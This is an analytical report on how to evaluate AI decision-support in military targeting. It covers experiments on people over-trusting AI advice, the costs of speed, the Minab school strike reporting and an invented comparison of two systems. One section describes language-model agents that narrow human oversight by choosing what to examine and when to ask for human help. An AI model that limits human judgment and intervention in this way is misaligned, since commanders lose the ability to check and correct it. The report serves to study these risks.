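A before-and-after test also needs a group that gets a second look without advice, because some people change their minds anyway. In the West Point aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues included rounds with no advice, but participants could not revise their answers in those rounds. The choice of advice also matters. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, the AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right whenever the participant's first answer was wrong. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot show whether people respond to the AI's own accuracy.

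Evaluators can avoid the need for a first judgment by randomly assigning crews to work on the same cases with or without AI, then comparing their choices. Crews without AI may need far longer, and the test needs many crews because some are better than others. Staff who have used the software for years may be out of practice at working without it, so the comparison could overstate the software's benefit. Withholding a tool at random is much easier to justify in an exercise than in combat.

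An evaluator can isolate the effect of ranking by showing reviewers the same options in different orders. If 70% choose option A when it comes first and 45% choose it when it comes second, listing it first raises its selection rate by 25 percentage points. The evaluator could also remove the best option and count how many reviewers ask for something else. This adds almost no time per item, but the evaluator has to mislead the reviewers, who may become suspicious. Altering rankings in a live operation could get people killed, so the method should be used only in exercises.

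The best way to find options that the software missed is to have a second human team work on the same case in parallel. This team lists its own options from the original data, without seeing the software's output. This roughly doubles the staff, and if the second team needs an hour, the comparison arrives too late to help with a moving launcher. The evaluator should also run two such teams on some of the cases. If they disagree in 30% of cases, a 35% disagreement rate with the AI-supported team is weak evidence that the AI caused the difference.

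### A robot's random advice on killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's judgments before and after a robot advised them. In the first of two experiments, 135 people each completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. Eight images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its answers were random.

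When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases. When it agreed, they kept it in 99%. Their first answers were 72% accurate, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Making the robot less humanlike changed little. People still reversed in 65% of disagreements with a machine that showed its answers in a text box.

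After the robot disagreed, participants' decisions about whether to fire the missile contradicted their first identification in 62% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. These figures include people who held fire after first identifying an enemy, so they do not measure additional killing. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

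Following the robot was reasonable if participants believed it was better at the task, because when two independent observers disagree about two equally likely answers, it makes sense to trust the more accurate one. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, but nobody told them how accurate either had been. Reviewers in an operations centre could make the same mistake if they never learn which recommendations were wrong.

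The participants were not a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military threat detection. They also deliberately made the symbols hard to remember. In the first experiment, people who reversed their first answer had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. The results therefore apply more to people who are unsure and cannot check than to an analyst who can replay the video.

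### Experiments with military participants

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used advice from a more familiar source. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in command-and-control simulations. They then faced an imaginary war with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million. Each cadet made a first choice, chose again after written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose a third time after advice to minimise civilian deaths.

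The first advice changed the choices of 30 cadets, or 48%. The rate was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21), although the groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their choices again after the second advice. In the end, about a third of all the cadets protected civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less.

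The study had no group without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the problem again. All the cadets also received the two pieces of advice in the same order. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study can show influence but not whether it made the choices better or worse.

When explaining their choices, cadets said in at most 8% of responses that they were simply following the adviser. In most responses, they gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or the duty of soldiers to accept risk. The reason a reviewer records in an audit trail may therefore be sincere and still leave out how the recommendation influenced it.

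To test how software influences people's work, Smith and colleagues asked 36 active-duty personnel to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. In some sessions, software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each cue. When rested, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the cues and 78.7% without them. They took 103 minutes with the cues and 89 without, but the evidence for a real difference in time was weak.

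The cues had little or no average effect on how many targets the operators found. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed because each session had only five main targets. The scoring was also stricter with the cues, since an operator who found a target but rejected the correct cue for it got no credit.

Operators accepted 27% of the false cues they saw. Their overall false-alarm rate was 82% with the cues and 80% without them, so they may have made many of the same errors without the software. The share of targets they found with the cues stayed steady through a night without sleep. Nobody worked without the cues that night, so the study does not show whether the software protected them from fatigue.

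At West Point, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched about as often after human advice as after AI advice, much as in the robot study. To learn what AI adds, an evaluator should therefore compare it with a human adviser as well as with no adviser. The West Point design could not test omission errors, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. A missing detection or option would cause this kind of error.

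*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, one of the newer studies without a military sample, reports face-matching experiments in which performance fell steeply whenever the AI's prediction was wrong, although mistakes had no consequences for the participants.

### When software decides what to look for

Agentic AI can itself start tasks and choose their order, so it has more ways to shape a decision than software that follows fixed steps. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models move both initiative (deciding what to do next, such as which sensor to point where) and interpretation (deciding what the information shows) away from people.

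In one of the paper's examples, a commander thinks a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which one. The agent finds a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, in images from three cameras and reports a probable truck with its reasoning. Before reporting, it may have chosen blue as the important clue, sent a drone to look for more of it and decided when it had enough evidence. If the hostage had put on a brown coat, the agent might have stopped looking at the right truck early. The commander could study the reported truck carefully without learning that another one deserved a second look.

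Older software needs people to specify in advance what it should look for. An agent can break a general instruction into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. It can also determine when to request human help, so a person's chance to intervene may depend on the agent.

International talks on military AI have focused on keeping human judgment and control suited to the context. Davidovic argues that people cannot exercise enough judgment and control over the parts of the kill chain where language-model agents work, because the agents have already done much of the interpreting. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justify using these agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, but rejects a ban on these uses as unrealistic.

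It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic uses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, to illustrate the task, but notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language-model agent. But interest is growing. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

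Commanders have always depended on other people's initiative and interpretation. A staff officer who briefs three options has usually discarded others, and an analyst decides which truck to watch. But a commander can ask the analyst why they ignored a truck, and different analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas one AI agent used in many operations centres could make the same mistake in all of them. A commander could require human approval before the agent discards a truck, which would return some of the initiative to people but take more time.

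The argument also applies to only some military AI. Wood and colleagues stress that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. For example, a model that draws boxes around vehicles interprets an image but does not decide which drone to send next. The paper's argument is conceptual, and experiments would help show whether people keep too little judgment over a particular agent. Running parallel teams could show how often the agent discards something that people would have pursued.

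### Can software widen the choice?

People leave out options too, especially when they are tired or rushed. In one DASH experiment, software produced more plans than the staff did. Software can also search more systematically than people. The system in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* tries many starting arrangements of forces to look for better ones.

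The software can help in this way without being very accurate. Probasco and colleagues report that few military models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. They warn against relying too much on such models, but note that people find them helpful for structuring decisions and challenging assumptions. In the yard case, a list that included "wait for the road" would have been useful even with a poor estimate of the wait. Where AI outperforms people at identifying threats, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, following its recommendations may save lives.

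A long list of options does not necessarily give a commander a wide choice, because many versions of the same strike may crowd out the one option to wait. Grouping the options by kind of action would help, but the best way to group them for a commander is still an open research question for the mechanised combat system.

An evaluator could measure whether software widens the choice by merging its options with those from a parallel human team and asking experts to pick the best one without knowing its source. Suppose that, in 100 exercise cases, the software displayed the experts' choice in 70 and the human team listed it in 55. The software would be the better single source, but in 30 cases only the human team would have listed the best option.

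Staff can get much of this benefit by writing down their own options before opening the software's list. They can then choose from both sets, and the log contains a first judgment to compare with the final one. This takes a few minutes, so it suits a planned strike on a bridge better than a strike on a launcher that is about to drive away.

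## Does a shorter time mean a better decision?

A shorter sensor-to-decision time helps an armed force only if the faster stage had been delaying the rest, the decisions are at least as sound as before, forces can act on them in time, and the results serve the mission within the law. A claim of military value can fail on any of these conditions even if every timestamp is correct.

### From a faster stage to a useful result

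Speeding up one stage of a process achieves little if the bottleneck is at another stage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined two tasks where AI might help: resupplying artillery with ammunition and scheduling daily air missions. In both cases, the main obstacle was access to data, not software development. Delivery companies already run similar scheduling software, but much of the data a military version would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

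In one of the study's examples, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. But pilots must be qualified to use that missile. If only the squadron knows who is qualified, the plan has to wait while someone calls to ask, even though the software can match aircraft to the target in seconds.

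Both systems are proposals, so their benefits have not been measured. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that assigning aircraft to targets, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, could take a few hours, including human review. They add that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the force also changes who decides, who validates the information and how people oversee the work.

Forces also need the means to act on faster decisions. The CSET study warns that artillery units will quickly run out of ammunition if targeting speeds up and resupply does not. Suppose an artillery unit has ammunition for 80 attacks, and trucks bring enough for another 20 each day. If AI raises the number of approved attacks from 10 a day to 60, the reserve lasts two days. After that, the unit can carry out only 20 attacks a day, which is twice the original number even though approvals have risen sixfold.

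Speed and soundness can improve together. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in the third DASH experiment, the best tool was faster than the human planners and a larger share of its plans were valid. But an evaluator has to measure soundness separately, because a correct approval and a mistaken one can have identical timestamps.

Even a correct and lawful strike can harm the mission. It may anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition or end local people's cooperation with the force. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could carry out a strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers argues that no fixed rule can settle the policy question, which makes it hard to automate. Software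 that shortens the legal and technical checks may therefore leave the policy adviser as the bottleneck, and commanders may be tempted to skip the policy review.

### When speed helps and when waiting helps

The case for speed is strongest in air defence. If a missile will hit in 30 seconds, a perfect decision after 40 seconds is useless. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. Summers points out that automated air defences do this only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

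Speed also matters against moving targets and in rescues, where a pilot in cold water may have only minutes to live. Sending a helicopter to the wrong place wastes time and may endanger its crew, but it usually does less harm than bombing the wrong building, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence in a rescue than in a strike.

In other cases, waiting brings better information. The British Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited for more radar data. Whether to wait depends on what operators could learn in the extra time and what harm the delay could cause.

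Suppose a centre detects 100 vehicles over a month, of which 80 are missile launchers and 20 are fuel trucks with civilian drivers. If it strikes each one immediately, it hits them all. If it waits ten minutes for a second drone each time, 20 launchers drive away. Analysts then identify 95% of the remaining vehicles correctly, so the centre hits 57 launchers and one truck. Waiting spares 19 trucks but lets 23 launchers escape. That may be the wrong choice if the launchers are about to fire on a city, but not if they cannot fire for hours. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and a second look is easier to arrange when the danger is not immediate.

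If faster software finds the launchers ten minutes sooner, the centre can use that time to take the second look and still strike at the same time as before. The decisions would be much better, even though the sensor-to-decision time would not improve.

### The cost of checking 6,000 solutions

A large number of machine solutions can create work for the people who check them. Officials reported separately that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced 6,000 or more solutions for about 20 problems, and that 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. The following illustration combines these figures, but neither the U.S. Department of War release nor DefenseScoop identifies the company with the 70% figure as one of those two.

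If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, or about 90 for each problem. Someone would have to find them, or at least avoid choosing one. At 30 seconds per solution, checking them all would take 50 hours.

A battle manager would not need to check every solution, because the tools ranked them. If each solution had an independent 70% chance of being valid, a manager who started at the top would need an average of 1.4 checks (1 ÷ 0.7) to find a valid one. All 20 problems would take about 29 checks, or 14 minutes.

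However, the errors were probably not independent. Ohlund estimated that one fix would have raised validity from 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that a single fault caused about two-thirds of the invalid solutions. Such a fault could invalidate most of the solutions to one problem and hardly affect the others. A manager might then reject a dozen solutions in a row, or take their similarity as a sign that they were right. Even at 90% validity, 600 of the 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

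A count of invalid solutions also leaves out tasks the software never attempted. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager at DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. People then have to notice that an answer is missing.

### Rework, reversals and needless decisions

If someone later reverses a decision, the original sensor-to-decision time leaves out the time spent correcting it. An evaluator can include the correction with a simple formula:

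average time to a settled decision = average time to the first decision + share reversed × average time to redo it

Suppose one centre decides in five minutes but reverses 20% of its decisions, and each correction takes 30 minutes. Its average time to a final decision is 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 minutes. Another centre takes eight minutes and reverses only 2%, so its average is 8.6 minutes. The second centre reaches a final decision sooner on average, even though its first decision takes three minutes longer.

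A reversal can be a good use of new information, as when a commander cancels a strike because children have entered the yard. A low reversal rate can also mean that nobody rechecks decisions before the missile hits, while they can still be reversed. The log should therefore give the reason for each reversal and whether the relevant evidence was already available at the first decision.

A fast decision can be sound on its own but needless or harmful in the wider plan. Two headquarters might each approve a strike on the same launcher within five minutes. Both decision times would be short and throughput would double, but the second missile would achieve nothing. A commander might also quickly approve an attack on a bridge that friendly forces need to cross the next day. To find such cases, an evaluator has to compare decisions with each other and with the wider plan.

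### What happens when time becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a headquarters' funding or an officer's promotion depended on sensor-to-decision time, staff could shorten it in several ways without making better decisions.

- Starting the clock late: they count from the moment an analyst confirms a detection instead of the sensor's observation.
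- Excluding hard cases: they reclassify any item that needs a lawyer as "deliberate planning" and leave it out of the average.
- Approving by default: the software records an approval unless someone objects within 20 seconds.
- Moving checks after the decision: an officer approves the target first, and staff check later whether the building is still in military use.

The last practice can be reasonable if the check happens before launch and can still stop the strike. The evaluator should then also report the time to final clearance, because the recorded approval is no longer the final decision.

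These examples are hypothetical. There appears to be no public record of a headquarters doing any of these things to improve its sensor-to-decision figures, but there are reports of people approving items with little checking and skipping safeguards to save time.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, describes an Army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the system. He later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information on why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and accepting a possible target is not the same as approving a strike. According to the same account, Maven can now process 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before language models. Earlier accounts described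 5,000 as a goal.

The Minab school strike may be a more serious case of skipping a check for speed. In July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were outdated and needed review. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two anonymous sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" while rushing to build target lists. The sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

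Aydogan (2026), citing the CNN report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. This order made sense if there was time to finish the list, because mobile targets change fastest. But the naval base beside the school could not move, so the usual reason for a quick decision did not apply. The hurry came from the plan for an overwhelming first assault. Postponing strikes on unverified fixed sites might have given Iran more time to evacuate or defend them, and commanders would have had to weigh that against the risk of hitting civilians.

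According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. No one from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has reportedly found some anomalies. If so, staff could spend some of the time that software saves on software-assisted checks.

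Semafor's earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that people working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But if the people who approved the strike could see the warnings that CNN described, they did have a reason. The logs should show who could see the warnings and whether anyone dismissed them.

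This suggests that pressure for speed can weaken checks even when there is no formal target. It does not show that anyone at Central Command was trying to improve a statistic, but a formal target would add to the pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list a similar risk, that when software moves information faster, leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment still needs.

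The Pentagon has one formal time target, a 30-day deadline for getting new commercial models to the armed forces. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that shortening evaluation to meet this deadline can defeat its purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and then avoid using it. The Pentagon would then meet the target without gaining a useful capability.

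### Measures beyond speed

The US Air Force has considered a wider set of measures. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Pentagon knows when JADC2 innovations are working*, in November 2022 Brig. Gen. Jeffery Valenzia, who then led the team that later ran DASH, described several: how much a technology speeds up or slows down decisions, how many errors it introduces, how the available options vary, and where the system is vulnerable.

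Valenzia also wanted to compare low-skill and high-skill battle managers in the same scenario, to see whether a tool narrows the gap between them. An average across both groups can hide a decline in one. Suppose a tool raises the share of valid plans from 50% to 80% among beginners but lowers it from 90% to 85% among experts. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 70% to 82.5%. The force would benefit from giving the tool to beginners, but it should find out why the experts got worse.

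His example of a vulnerability was a kill chain that depends on a single node, such as a relay or data centre, that an enemy can easily destroy or jam. A system that reaches decisions in five minutes throughout an exercise might reach none in a war if it loses that node. Evaluators can test this by disconnecting the node and timing the same cases again.

A year later, Air Force officials described two broad measures and said more might follow, according to C4ISRNET's *Here are metrics used to measure US Air Force networking success* (2023). The two measures were how quickly the service could task and coordinate forces and how easily its systems could accept new technology. The published DASH results cover speed, quantity and validity, but not Valenzia's comparison of skill levels or his test for vulnerable nodes.

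Good decisions also depend on good information. Perry, Signori and Boon (2004), in *Exploring Information Superiority*, a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, measured information by its completeness, correctness and currency (how up to date it is). For sensors, they suggested the following completeness score:

completeness = c₁ × (1 − e^(−c₂))

Here, c₁ is the share of enemy units that the sensors detect, c₂ is the share of the area they cover, and e is about 2.718. If sensors detect 80% of enemy units and cover the whole area, the score is 0.8 × 0.632, or about 0.51. Even perfect detection and coverage give only 0.63, so the score is better for comparing sensor systems than for measuring what percentage of the true situation they capture.

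For correctness, Perry and colleagues suggested e^(−A), where A measures how far the estimate is from the truth. A perfect estimate scores 1, and the score falls towards zero as the error grows. This works in an experiment, where the organisers know the truth. In real operations, they used the spread of the sensors' reports instead, with closely grouped reports scoring higher. But closely grouped reports can still be wrong. Three images might give the exact location of a building without showing that it had become a school.

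Perry and colleagues called a measurable link between combat results and better command and intelligence systems "extremely elusive". Their method stopped at shared awareness, meaning how well a team understands the situation together, and left decisions and actions for later work. Faster or better information may well improve combat results, but an evaluator cannot assume that it does.

### A one-page comparison of two systems

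The invented report below compares two systems in an exercise. Similar crews used each system on the same 1,000 simulated missile-launcher cases. The software recommended a strike in every case. The organisers knew that 950 of these recommendations were sound and 50 were wrong. Reviewers decided every case, though sometimes too late.

| Measure | Faster system | Slower system |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensor-to-decision time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
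| 95th percentile | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Median time with the main data link jammed (separate test) | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median review time | 20 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Sound strikes approved in time (of 950) | 893 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | 20 | 43 |
| Rejected by beginners (of 25 they saw) | 6 | 21 |
| Rejected by experienced reviewers (of 25 they saw) | 14 | 22 |
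| Best option missing from the screen (of 100 sampled cases) | 18 | 6 |
| Decisions that investigators could reconstruct from the log (of 100 sampled) | 71 | 98 |
| Launchers that fired before a strike | 19 | 32 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 30 | 7 |

Reviewers using the faster system approved 38 more sound strikes in time than those using the slower one, and 13 fewer launchers fired. But they also approved 23 more strikes on wrong targets. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong recommendations rejected is about 26% to 55% for the faster system and 73% to 94% for the slower one, so the two don't overlap.

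If only these two outcomes count, the faster system is better when a launch does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong strike (23 ÷ 13). That could be true if the missiles are aimed at a crowded base and most of the wrong targets are empty decoys. If the wrong targets are occupied houses, the slower system is likely to be better. A single combined score would hide the judgment about relative harm in its weights.

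Other rows in the table could change the choice. The faster system becomes the slower of the two if an enemy jams the main data link. It also depends more on experienced reviewers, whom a growing army may not have. When something goes wrong, investigators cannot reconstruct about three in ten of its decisions from the log, so the system will be harder to improve.

The buyer could also keep the faster software and give reviewers more time. Adding 130 seconds to each review would match the slower system's review time and raise the median decision time to about four minutes, which is still less than five. This would require more reviewers. It would also require another test, because extra time may not help if the screen lacks the evidence reviewers need.

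### Can armed forces afford so many measures?

A reasonable objection is that a page like this would take a lot of work to produce. Planted errors need careful preparation, comparisons need extra crews, and analysts studying old decisions are unavailable for new ones. With a dozen measures, a programme manager could also choose whichever looks best.

Evaluators can calculate time percentiles and review times from a good log with little extra work. In exercises, they can use samples to test review quality and influence, and repeat the tests after major software changes. Choosing the main measures before seeing the results makes it harder to select the flattering ones.

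Outcomes in war are much harder to observe. Witnesses may be dead or unreachable, and the effect on the campaign may remain unclear for years. Still, reviewing past strikes, as Steven Feldstein proposed at the September 2026 congressional hearing, could help investigators learn more than they do now. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said there that information on military AI had often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers instead of governments, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Such reports are valuable but tend to concern the worst cases and cannot give an error rate.

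Investigators could estimate how often strikes hit the wrong target by examining a random sample. If they examined 400 of the 13,000 reported strikes in Iran and found that 40 had hit the wrong target, the error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. But the Pentagon has been cutting the staff most likely to do this work. Citing ProPublica, Straight Arrow News reports that the administration eliminated about 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mission, which once had around 200 people. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts.

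Investigators should also report the cases they cannot resolve. Suppose they find 30 wrong targets and 270 correct ones among the 400 strikes but cannot resolve the other 100. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives an error rate of 10%. Depending on what happened in those cases, the true rate in the sample could be from 7.5% to 32.5%.
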